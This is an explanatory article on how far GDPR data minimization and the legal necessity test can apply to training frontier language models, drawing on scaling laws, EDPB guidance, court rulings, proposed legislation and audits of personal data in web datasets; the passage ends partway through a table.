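# How far data minimization is compatible with training capable frontier models

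## What data minimization asks and how frontier models use data

Data minimization is the principle in data protection law that an organization may process only the personal data its purpose requires. Its best-known wording is in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), which requires such data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", judged against the organization's reason for processing it. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time, learn from trillions of words. Much of that text comes from the public web, where many pages are about people. Whether a developer can build such a model and still satisfy the principle is partly a legal question and partly an engineering question about how much of that personal data the model needs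 to be capable.

### The legal terms

Thomas Helbing's *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, describes data minimization as a review against the purpose, with no absolute limit on volume. A hospital may therefore lawfully hold millions of medical records, while a newsletter may break the rule by requiring dates of birth from a few hundred readers. Britain's regulator, the ICO, tells organizations to work out the minimum personal data their purpose needs and hold no more. *Principles of Data Protection*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, adds that an organization should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means.

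So what data counts as necessary depends largely on how the developer describes the purpose. Article 5 requires purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate, and it makes the controller (the organization that decides why and how to process the data) responsible for demonstrating compliance. A developer must therefore show that a training run needed the data. European regulators have begun to issue guidelines on what this means for a model that has no single purpose.

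Article 4(1) of the GDPR, quoted in the Data Protection Commission's *What is personal data?*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes publicly available information. An identifier is text that points to one person, such as a name, an email address or an account number; engineers often use the term PII, for personally identifiable information. Personal data is the broader term, because a description can single someone out without naming them. According to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data (Article 4(1) GDPR)*, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to work out who they are. Special category data is personal data on health, religion, politics, sexuality and similar matters, and the GDPR protects it more strictly.

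A single web page can contain identifiers, special category data and other personal data. Suppose a running club in a small town posts a notice that its treasurer, Maria Keller, will run her first half-marathon since being diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. The club mentions that she teaches chemistry at the town's only secondary school and gives an email address for sponsors. Her name and the email address are identifiers, and her diagnosis is special category data. All the information about Keller, including the race and her job, is personal data. Even if the club deletes the name and email address, anyone who knows the school can still tell who the runner is, so the diagnosis can still be linked to her.

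The answer can depend on who holds the text. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pseudonymized data (records in which codes replace names) in EDPS v SRB. According to Legiscope's *What Is Personal Data Under GDPR?*, the court held that such data is personal only for a holder that is reasonably likely to be able to re-identify the people in it. That may help a company that receives one coded file, but it probably helps a model developer less, because a developer that strips the name from the club's notice may well hold the school's staff page in the same collection.

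### From web page to model

Training starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of such pages, and add their own. They also buy and make data. In the *Amazon Transparency Report*, which contains its answers to a questionnaire from the Stanford research center CRFM, Amazon listed licensing, crawling, synthetic generation (text that a model writes) and human annotation as the sources for its Nova models, without giving quantities.

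Software then extracts the readable text and throws away menus, advertisements and layout code. It would keep the running club's notice, since that is the main text of its page.

Developers then filter the data, removing duplicates, pages in unwanted languages, and documents that a rule or a small classifier flags as low quality. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes filtering out mass-produced and templated web pages to lower the risk of model collapse, the degradation that can follow when models train on machine output. Some developers also edit the documents they keep. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes software that replaces email addresses and numeric identifiers, such as phone numbers, with placeholders, so the rest of the document stays usable for training. The company applies this only to text it collected itself, reasoning that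 the publishers of public datasets have already dealt with personal information.

The GDPR counts collection and storage as processing, so a developer that discards a page at the filtering stage has already processed the personal data on it. To collect less data, the developer would have to narrow the crawl, because filters only limit what reaches the model.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Software cuts documents into tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The loss is the model's average prediction error. After each batch of tokens, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a detailed account of six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, reports that the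 7-billion-parameter model went through 1.1 million of these adjustments, each based on about 20 million tokens.

This procedure does not separate general knowledge from knowledge about individuals. A model trained on the club's notice lowers its loss by predicting "treasurer" after Keller's name, just as it does by predicting "oxygen" after "hydrogen and". One notice among billions of pages may leave no usable trace, though a trace is more likely if the crawl picked up the same text hundreds of times.

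Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on worked demonstrations and then on tasks, with a scoring program or another model rewarding good results. Between pretraining and post-training, the largest K2-Horizon model was also trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Its post-training demonstrations came to 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the 15.1 trillion used in pretraining. Most of the training text therefore enters in pretraining, although post-training can bring in more intimate material if a developer uses its customers' conversations.

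### How much text the models use

In early 2022 most of the largest language models had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted a formula of the kind researchers call a scaling law:

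L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

- E, which they estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the penalty for a limited amount of training text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

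Using less text raises the last term. Halving D multiplies it by 2^0.28, or about 1.21, and a hundredfold cut multiplies it by about 3.6. At 15 trillion tokens the term is about 0.08, so halving the data would add about 0.02 to the loss, and a hundredfold cut would add about 0.22. For comparison, the formula's predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models, differ by only about 0.06, while their scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, differed by 7.6 percentage points.

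These figures are only a first guide, because fifteen trillion tokens is thirty times the largest amount in the experiments, and none of the training runs behind the fit went through its data more than once. A more basic limit for data minimization is that D only counts tokens, so the formula gives the same penalty for losing a billion tokens of spam as for losing a billion tokens of biography.

The formula also leads to a famous rule of thumb for the ratio of training tokens to parameters, D/N. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Minimizing the loss with C fixed gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which means the two penalties balance once each is weighted by its exponent. The best ratio therefore changes with the budget as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that α and β turn out to be nearly equal, so the exponent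 is close to zero and the best ratio hardly changes.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best ratio for a given computing budget was about 20 training tokens per parameter, with 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with 1 trillion. This ratio is less certain than its reputation suggests, because it varies with the estimation method. For a 67-billion-parameter model, taking the best runs directly from the training curves gave 1.5 trillion tokens, while the fitted formula gave 4.1 trillion, or about 61 per parameter. A direct test supported the general approach of training a smaller model on more data. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same computing budget as Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0, and it also did better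 on factual questions that a model answers from its parameters alone.

Developers have since gone far past 20 tokens per parameter. The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, which excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers have a reason to train them on much more text than the rule recommends. The table gives some examples, including Moonshot AI's model from *Kimi K2* (2025), which is unrelated to the two other K2s here. Several are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, the last column shows training tokens per active parameter.

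| Model | Pretraining tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter (rounded) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.3 trillion | 280 billion | 1 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 480 | *Kimi K2* |
| K2-Horizon, largest | 15.1 trillion | 24 billion | 640 | *K2-Horizon* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
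| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,500 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| K2-Horizon, 7B | 21.9 trillion | 7 billion | 3,200 | *K2-Horizon* |

The ratio depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, and dividing by that total brings its ratio back down to about 21 tokens per parameter. The absolute amounts of text are less ambiguous, and other 2026 models used less than DeepSeek's. A.X K2 was trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens and the model in *Motif 3* (2026) on 12.5 trillion. General web documents make up the largest part of the Motif 3 data. These developers publish their token counts, but the companies behind the strongest closed models generally do not. DeepSeek estimated that its own best model was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

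Some of these tokens are synthetic rather than scraped. The K2-Horizon team produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Some of these are rewrites of existing documents and may retain information about the people in the originals.

Some researchers still use the old ratio. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts designs, trains its models on about 20 tokens per active parameter. This affects how well the results of a small experiment on removing data apply to a frontier model, which may see thirty or a hundred times as much text per active parameter.

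### Three things a developer can reduce

"Using less data" can mean using fewer documents, using documents with less personal content, or producing a model that retains less about people. Each of these can change without the others changing.

A smaller corpus can contain a higher proportion of personal data. For example, a strict quality filter might reduce a corpus of 10 billion pages, 1 billion of which contain personal data, to the best 100 million. If the filter favors news, biography and reference works, 60 million of the remaining pages might contain personal data. The number of pages with personal data would fall from 1 billion to 60 million, but their share of the corpus would rise from 10 percent to 60 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues also distinguished between quantity and frequency when they warned that with larger scraped datasets "the quantity (if not the frequency)" of private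 information grows.

Editing personal content out of the text can leave the corpus almost as large as before. The placeholders in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* are a mild version of this. In the running club's notice, they would replace the email address but leave the name, the job and the diagnosis. A more thorough edit would remove names and identifying details from all 10 billion pages and barely change the token count. Because the loss formula depends only on that count, it would predict almost no increase in loss, so only an experiment can show how such an edit affects the model.

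How much training data a model retains depends on the model as well as the corpus. DeepSeek's two V4 models trained on nearly the same amount of text, but Pro has more than five times as many parameters as Flash. On Simple-QA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the pretrained Pro model scored 55.2 and Flash 30.1. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, they scored 87.5 and 86.9. The comparison is not controlled, and the questions test general facts rather than private facts about individuals, but it suggests that two models can train on similar amounts of text and reason about equally well, yet retain very different amounts of it. A developer could therefore try to limit what the model stores, or what anyone can extract from it by prompting, without changing the training documents. The developer would still have collected and processed every page, so reducing retention does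 not address objections to the crawl.

The question is then which of these reductions harm capability, how much, and at what scale. Different capabilities need to be considered separately, since a change that leaves reasoning intact may damage recall of facts. Scale can also change the answer. The *K2-Horizon* team chose a training mix heavy in web text because it relied on the benchmark scores it predicted for full-size runs rather than those it measured in small experiments.

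## How the legal necessity test applies to a general-purpose model

Measurements of how much capability a model loses when it trains on less personal data can also help show whether the training is lawful. Under the GDPR's necessity test, a developer may not process personal data if an equally effective and less intrusive way of achieving its purpose exists. The developer has to meet this test under two provisions. Article 5(1)(c), the data minimization principle, limits all processing to what is necessary. Article 6 requires a legal basis, and the one AI developers usually choose has its own necessity condition.

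The legal basis for scraping personal data to train a model is legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. Consent is impractical because a company that scrapes the web has no contact with most of the people on the pages. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the EU's national regulators, has published two documents on how legitimate interests apply to AI. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) told regulators to look at how much personal data a developer processes and whether the amount is proportionate to its interest. The second document, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (EDPB, 2026), is a draft adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, so a final version may differ.

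### The test step by step

The developer starts by stating its interest. The EDPB accepts an interest as legitimate if it is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative, and gives developing a conversational agent as an example. For a general-purpose model whose uses are still undecided, the EDPB recommends stating the objective of the development, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and internal or external to the organization. "A commercial model for outside customers" would probably suffice, but that description gives a regulator almost no basis for deciding which web pages the developer needs.

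The processing must also serve the stated purpose, which lawyers call suitability. Web text as a whole easily meets this condition, since language models acquire most of their abilities by pretraining on it. Some kinds of personal data in that text may not. A model benefits from learning what a phone number looks like, but it is hard to see what an assistant gains from learning the actual numbers in a directory.

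The developer must then rule out alternatives that are less intrusive and equally effective. The EDPB says that narrowing the collection criteria, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial" here. It also names pseudonymized and synthetic data as possible alternatives.

This step does not oblige a developer to mask training text if doing so makes the model clearly worse, because masking is then not an "equally effective" alternative. Deciding what counts as equally effective is difficult. Suppose masking lowers a benchmark score from 80.0 to 79.8, while repeated training runs on identical data differ by 0.3 points. A regulator could reasonably treat the two models as equally effective. If the score fell to 75, the developer would have a good argument for keeping the text unmasked. The guidelines contain no numerical metric for the cases in between.

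Processing that passes these steps can still fail the last one, in which the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB gives more weight to sensitive or private information and to what people could reasonably expect. People can expect AI developers to collect what they upload to an open platform that warns its users about scraping, but not what they upload to a platform that blocks scrapers and forbids AI training.

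The guidelines give an example of a text model that would generally pass the balancing test. Its developer uses only freely accessible sources where people have "manifestly made the content public", leaves out copyrighted material whose owners object, and takes measures against memorization, among other safeguards. This corpus is much narrower than a general crawl. The running club's notice about Maria Keller's half-marathon and her multiple sclerosis is freely accessible, but the club published it, not Keller. A developer cannot tell from the page whether she agreed to make her diagnosis public, let alone check this for billions of pages.

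Developers can also tip the balance in their favor with extra safeguards, such as an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts. The EDPB says that measures the law already requires do not count as extra. But its list of extra safeguards includes excluding certain sources by default, which it describes there as important for data minimization, itself a legal requirement. So it is unclear how much minimizing data helps a developer in the balancing step.

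### What the EDPB expects developers to do

Paragraphs 35 to 38 of the guidelines cover data minimization. The EDPB confirms that developers may train on very large datasets, but the principle prohibits processing personal data that is not necessary, relevant or adequate. The developer should assess this before scraping begins. The EDPB then lists measures for each stage, and the table applies them to the running club's notice.

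| Stage | Measure | Likely effect on the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Consider synthetic data instead of personal data | Avoids the page if generated text is good enough |
| Before collection | Define precise collection criteria | Depends on whether the criteria cover small local sites |
| Before collection | Map and inventory the data | None directly |
| Before collection | Filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions or location data | Probably none |
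| Before collection | Exclude types of site that structurally contain such data, such as social networks used mainly by minors | Probably none |
| Before collection | Exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a robots.txt file | Excludes the page only if the club has set this up |
| During and after | Filter out data with a recognizable format | Removes the email address |
| During and after | Replace real data with synthetic data where feasible | Could keep the appeal for sponsors and drop Keller |
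| During and after | Anonymize or pseudonymize where feasible | Depends on whether the software also removes the school and the job |

The measures that developers can easily apply to billions of pages do little for Keller, because her diagnosis appears in ordinary prose on an ordinary website. Replacing and anonymizing text would protect her, but the EDPB asks for this only where feasible. It adds stricter duties for special category data such as her diagnosis, including deletion as soon as the developer identifies the data, but that duty doesn't help her if nobody identifies it.

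A developer that trains on a ready-made dataset still has these duties. In principle, the EDPB treats the company that scraped the data and the company that trains on it as each responsible for its own processing. So SK Telecom's reason for masking only the text it collected itself would not be enough on its own in the EU.

Industry has objected to the requirement to assess necessity before scraping. In *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025), CIPL, a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, argues that model development is exploratory and that the relevance of a category of data often becomes clear only during testing. This is a fair point about a company's first model but a weaker one about its fifth. By then, the developer has records of what data it collected and discarded for the previous four and how the results changed, which it can use as evidence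 in the next assessment.

### The purpose problem

The necessity test compares data with a purpose, so a vague purpose can leave it with little to exclude. The argument runs as follows.

1. Personal data is necessary if the purpose requires it.
2. The developer's purpose is to build a capable general-purpose model.
3. Such a model should be able to handle any subject and any style of writing, so almost any text could improve it at something.
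4. The purpose therefore requires almost any text, including almost any text about people.

If this is right, data minimization formally applies to general-purpose models but has no practical effect on them. CIPL accepts something close to the third premise when it says that AI's broad uses make it difficult to define a "main purpose" and therefore to limit collection.

Text can improve a model without being necessary, however, so the conclusion does not follow. CIPL itself summarizes the law as requiring that processing be essential, "not merely useful". A page containing personal data might slightly improve a model's grasp of sponsorship appeals, but the developer does not need it if thousands of pages without personal data would do the same. The argument therefore shows at most that almost all text is relevant, but Article 5 also requires personal data to be limited to what is necessary.

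This still leaves the developer with a purpose so broad that nobody can say when the model is good enough. The natural remedy is to require narrower purposes. Instead of "a capable general model", a developer could list specific uses, such as writing code, translating, summarizing documents, explaining science and answering questions about public affairs. CIPL recommends something similar in its own necessity test, which starts with the organization defining a specific purpose and metrics for success.

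Such a list helps most when it identifies something the model does not have to do. For example, few developers would say that their assistant needs to know a small-town chemistry teacher's medical history. Once the purpose excludes knowledge of private individuals, the developer can no longer justify training on Keller's name and diagnosis by saying that the model should know them.

A narrower purpose might still justify keeping the rest of the page. An assistant that helps people write to sponsors or talk about living with an illness probably has to learn from text in which people do these things. So narrower purposes often give a reason to edit a document rather than discard it. They also require a line between private individuals and public figures, since an assistant should be able to name a country's prime minister. A developer that writes its own list of purposes can make it as long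 as it likes, so a regulator would have to check whether the company really evaluates and sells the model for each one.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, propose applying purpose limits to the trained model and its context of use, not only to the training data. That would help a regulator stop a company from repurposing a medical model to screen job applicants. It would do less for the purpose problem, because a developer could accept strict limits on use and still argue that it needed the whole web to train the model.

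### The single-record problem

A different difficulty arises when the test concerns one person at a time, and it leads to the opposite result.

1. A developer may process a person's data only if that processing is necessary.
2. If the developer removed Keller's notice, the model would be just as capable.
3. Processing Keller's data is therefore unnecessary.
4. The same is true of every other person in the corpus.
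5. The developer should therefore remove everyone's data.

The second premise is almost certainly true. In the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, removing a 300-token notice from a 15-trillion-token corpus raises the predicted loss by about half a trillionth, which is too small for any benchmark to detect.

The last step is mistaken because removing everything at once can do harm even if each removal is harmless while everything else stays in place. Five billion notices of this length would make up a tenth of the corpus, and removing them all would raise the predicted loss by about 0.0025. A developer could at least estimate that effect, although the effect of removing one person's notice is too small to measure. Similarly, a medical trial needs enough patients even though it rarely depends on any one of them.

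Even 0.0025 is small, about a twenty-fifth of the difference between the formula's predictions for Gopher and Chinchilla. The formula cannot show whether text about people teaches a model something that other text does not, but it suggests that a developer has to justify keeping a tenth of its corpus by what those pages contain rather than by the number of tokens.

CIPL argues for flexibility, but its position also raises the single-record problem. It accepts very large collections of personal data on the condition that "each data point serves a legitimate and necessary purpose". Hardly any single page in a web corpus could meet that condition, so no large language model would pass if the condition were read literally.

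The better approach is to judge necessity by category. A developer can remove a whole category, such as phone numbers, local news or health forums, and train a comparison model without it. If that model is equally capable, the developer does not need the category. The EDPB's list of measures already takes this approach by referring to categories of data and of websites. When discussing the duty to notify people, the Board also weighs the effort of notifying them against the effects for the whole dataset rather than for each piece of data, although that rule does not govern necessity.

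In a precedent that CIPL describes, a pharmaceutical company asked France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, for permission to process the records of all active patients at the medical centers taking part in a research project. Most of them did not have prostate cancer, the disease relevant to the project. The CNIL refused because the scale was disproportionate. It could see that a large group of patients had little to do with the project's purpose, so it did not have to decide whether the study needed any particular patient's records.

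Web text is harder to divide, and the result of the test can depend on how the developer divides it. Removing "notices from running clubs in small towns" will have no effect on the model, while removing "all text that mentions a person" will almost certainly damage it. A developer that wants to keep its data therefore has a reason to choose broad categories, and a privacy campaigner has a reason to propose narrow ones. A regulator could limit such choices by fixing the categories before anyone runs the experiment and basing them on differences that matter to people, such as whether the text concerns health or whether its subject is a public figure.

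Categories of training data can also substitute for one another. A model can learn who leads each government from either news reports or encyclopedia articles, so removing one might do no harm, while removing both would leave a gap in its knowledge. A developer that tested each category separately would wrongly conclude that it needs neither. It would have to test combinations and, where several work equally well, choose the one that intrudes least on people.

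Even when a category of data is necessary, collecting all of it may not be. If a model needs some forum posts to learn how people discuss illness, a tenth of the available posts may be enough. CIPL's test also calls for evidence of how much data is needed, including whether the returns from collecting more flatten out.

The single-record argument holds without changes when a person asks a developer to leave them out. Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It can hardly claim that its model depends on Keller's notice. But the request has to come before training because, as the EDPB points out, personal data is hard to delete from a trained model.

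### How a German court applied the test

The Higher Regional Court in Cologne addressed several of these questions on 23 May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training its AI on posts that adult users of Facebook and Instagram had made public (case 15 UKl 2/25). The court ruled after a preliminary examination in urgent proceedings brought by a consumer organization, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Meta planned to start the training on 27 May.

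According to the court's press statement, Meta had a legitimate purpose and could not achieve it by equally effective, less intrusive means. The court reasoned that training undoubtedly requires large amounts of data, which nobody can reliably and completely anonymize. It thus considered the posts collectively and did not require Meta to show that it needed any particular user's posts.

The court's reasoning about full anonymization is convincing, but that is the only alternative it considers. A developer can also reduce personal data without fully anonymizing it, for example by using half the posts, leaving out groups about health, or replacing more of the indirect identifiers. If one of these options produced an equally good model, Meta's original plan would have gone beyond what was necessary, even if the option left some data identifiable. Testing this requires a comparison between trained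 models, which a court can hardly obtain in the few days before a training run begins.

In the balancing step, the court relied partly on EDPB Opinion 28/2024. It noted that Meta would use only posts that search engines could also find, and that users could prevent the use of their posts by objecting or making them private. The training data would not contain unique identifiers such as users' names, email addresses or postal addresses. The court accepted that the data would include information about third parties and minors, as well as special category data, but did not think this outweighed Meta's interest.

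The decision helps Meta more than it helps developers that scrape other companies' websites, because Meta had its users' contact details and could tell them its plans in advance. A company that scrapes the running club's website has no comparable way to reach Keller.

### How much usefulness developers may have to give up

CIPL maintains that the purpose of minimization is "not to mandate data reduction at the expense of effectiveness or utility". This is a largely correct description of the necessity step, since a clearly worse alternative is not equally effective. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein agree with part of it. In a paper CIPL cites, they reject the idea that minimization simply means using less data, and argue that large datasets can be essential for preventing biased results.

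CIPL's statement leaves out the balancing step. If the harm to people outweighs the developer's interest, the developer must reduce the harm or find another legal basis, even if the model gets worse. In the EDPB's example, a company collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no extra measures to protect the data or prevent misuse. The company cannot rely on legitimate interests, however useful the recordings are.

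The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has written that large amounts of training data do not necessarily produce better results. He recommends well-structured datasets and quality over quantity, according to heise online's *ChatGPT & Co.: EU data protection officer defends data minimization*. Whether he is right about frontier models is an empirical question that he and CIPL could in principle settle with the same experiments.

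Their disagreement with Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, is harder to settle that way because it concerns the purposes for which data may be used. CIPL wants organizations and regulators to permit "socially beneficial secondary purposes", while Korff objects to loosening purpose limitation. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarizes an essay in which he argues that the EU's AI Act already weakens purpose limitation and the protection of sensitive data where people need them most. In comments on the EDPB's earlier guidelines on legitimate interests, Korff (2024) also found the EDPB's position on sensitive data unclear, particularly for data scraped to train AI. If Korff is right about purposes, CIPL's flexibility would weaken minimization indirectly, because each additional purpose makes more data necessary.

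A developer's failure to meet the test does not necessarily make it unlawful for others to use the model. In *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025), the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, considers it plausible that foundation models contain special category data that developers collected unlawfully. Citing an EDPB analysis, it nevertheless concludes that Dutch and European organizations do not automatically break the law by using those models.

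### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would add an article to the GDPR recognizing the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests and demonstrate safeguards, including data minimization and an unconditional right to object.

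The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, changed their position on this article during 2026. They opposed it in their draft of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 May they had again suggested in a new draft that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported for the news service MLex. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October.

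According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the agreed text, Article 88bis would let companies process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. The balancing test would remain, and safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing. Special category data could be present only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if it could not, keep it out of the model's output.

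Neither KIberblick nor the privacy group noyb mentions a separate duty of minimization in the Council's article, although the Commission's proposal included one. In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026), noyb complains that the article's safeguards merely repeat existing duties. The omission may have limited effect, because a legal basis under Article 6 does not replace the principles in Article 5, and developers would still have to limit personal data to what is necessary. But an explicit duty would have given regulators a firmer basis for demanding evidence about training sets in particular.

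Noyb goes further and says that the text would make AI processing automatically lawful and that companies' profits would typically override people's rights. This seems to conflict with KIberblick's account, since Article 6(1)(f) contains the balancing test. Noyb's claim is more persuasive as a prediction that regulators and courts may find it harder to rule against a developer once lawmakers have named AI training as a legitimate interest.

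None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only then. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, whereas noyb says Germany supported the AI article. Both could be true, because a government can support one article and reject the package. Some of the people who would have to apply the new rules are also skeptical. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64 percent opposed using personal data for AI without prior consent, according to *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026).

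### The tests in California and Maryland

Some American states also have minimization rules. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business's use of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. As under the GDPR, much therefore depends on how the business describes its purpose.

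Maryland has a stricter rule. As CIPL describes it, the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate for providing or maintaining a particular product or service that the consumer requested. This largely removes the purpose problem, because the consumer's request defines the purpose instead of the company's own description. If someone asks a chatbot to check a tenancy agreement, the company would struggle to argue that training its next model on the conversation is necessary to answer the request, though it might argue that training helps to maintain the service.

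Maryland's rule would be close to a ban if it applied to scraped text, since Keller never requested anything from a model developer. But both states exclude much publicly available information from their definitions of personal data, and the GDPR does not. Most of a web crawl may therefore fall outside the Maryland rule, while the GDPR's more flexible test applies to every page about an identifiable living person.

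## What personal data web training sets contain

Nobody outside the frontier developers can count the people in their training data, so researchers have instead audited public datasets, most of which come from Common Crawl. Its crawl for November 2026 alone contains 2.2 billion pages, too many to read, so auditors rely on software and estimates.

### How an audit works

Auditors take a random sample of the dataset, or all of it if their software is fast enough. They run a program that flags possible personal data, check some of the flagged items by hand, and scale up the result:

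estimated total = items flagged × share confirmed by hand ÷ share of the dataset sampled

If a program flags 1,000 possible passport numbers in a thousandth of a dataset, and 40 of the 100 that auditors check are real, the estimate for the whole dataset is 400,000 real passport numbers.

Each step has a weakness. A random sample can miss the rare page that lists thousands of people. The software mostly finds text with a recognizable pattern, and often only in English. Checking by hand removes false alarms but cannot reveal what the software missed, because the auditors only look at what it flagged. The margin of error on the final estimate covers only random variation in the sample, not missed items or mistakes in checking.

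### The CommonPool audit

CommonPool is a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images gathered from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. An audit of it shows in unusual detail what a web crawl picks up, but the results do not carry over directly to text because developers use such datasets to train image models.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a random 12.8 million samples, or 0.1 percent of the dataset. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. The researchers extracted the visible text from the remaining images, ran Microsoft's detection tool Presidio on that text and on the captions, and added keyword searches. They then inspected the flagged images.

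The researchers found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licenses, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. They give examples of these rather than a total, but they did estimate the number of résumés, counting cover letters as résumés. A keyword search led to 3,634 images they could download, of which 805 showed a legible document that was not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page that matched the document on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year.

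Scaling up from 168 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole dataset, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The paper's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that interval. The count is strict because it leaves out everyone without a public profile and every résumé the keywords missed. Scaling up from the 805 legible documents instead would give about 800,000, though some of the documents may describe invented people.

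Most of the 168 documents disclosed contact details, and 112 gave a physical address. Many included a photo or a date and place of birth. Some revealed religion, race, disability, marital status, a criminal record or a government identification number. The writers also disclosed other people's data, including their children's dates of birth and their references' contact details. The writers probably wanted employers to see all this, but few can have expected a model developer to collect it, since most of the images the researchers could date went online before 2022.

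The main precaution CommonPool's curators took was software that blurs faces when someone downloads the images. Hong and colleagues tested it by running a second face detector on 100,000 random images. It flagged faces in 1,445 images where the curators' software had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them. This implies that the blurring misses faces in 100 to 119 million images across the full dataset. Most of the missed faces were small and hard to recognize, but 52 of the 854 images came with a name and 48 showed a child.

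Users can also turn the blurring off, and the dataset includes the coordinates of every detected face, which makes the faces easy to extract. The curators found that models trained on blurred and unblurred images performed similarly on their benchmarks. This is relevant to the necessity test because it means training did not require recognizable faces, at least for those benchmarks.

Blurring doesn't change captions or the hidden data that cameras attach to photos. In a sample of 5,000 images with location tags, 28.6 percent included precise coordinates, and about 6 percent of those also included a full name. People can request removal through an opt-out tool, but only if they discover they are in the dataset. The download program follows "do not crawl" tags on individual images but ignores robots.txt, the file that contains a website's rules for crawlers. When a website blocks access to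 an image, the caption and link stay in the dataset.

### Identifiers per million tokens

Most audits of text datasets count identifiers with a fixed format. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten corpora for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and checked up to 100 matches of each kind per corpus. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) later used stricter rules to search one of the same corpora, The Pile, which combines 22 English datasets, including research papers, web pages and subtitles.

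Dividing each estimate by the size of its corpus gives rates that can be compared across corpora. C4, a filtered English corpus from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, contains about 7.6 million email addresses in 153.6 billion tokens, or about 50 per million tokens.

| Corpus | Email addresses per million tokens | Phone numbers per million tokens | IP addresses per million tokens | Source of counts |
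|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50 | 128 | 5 | Elazar and colleagues |
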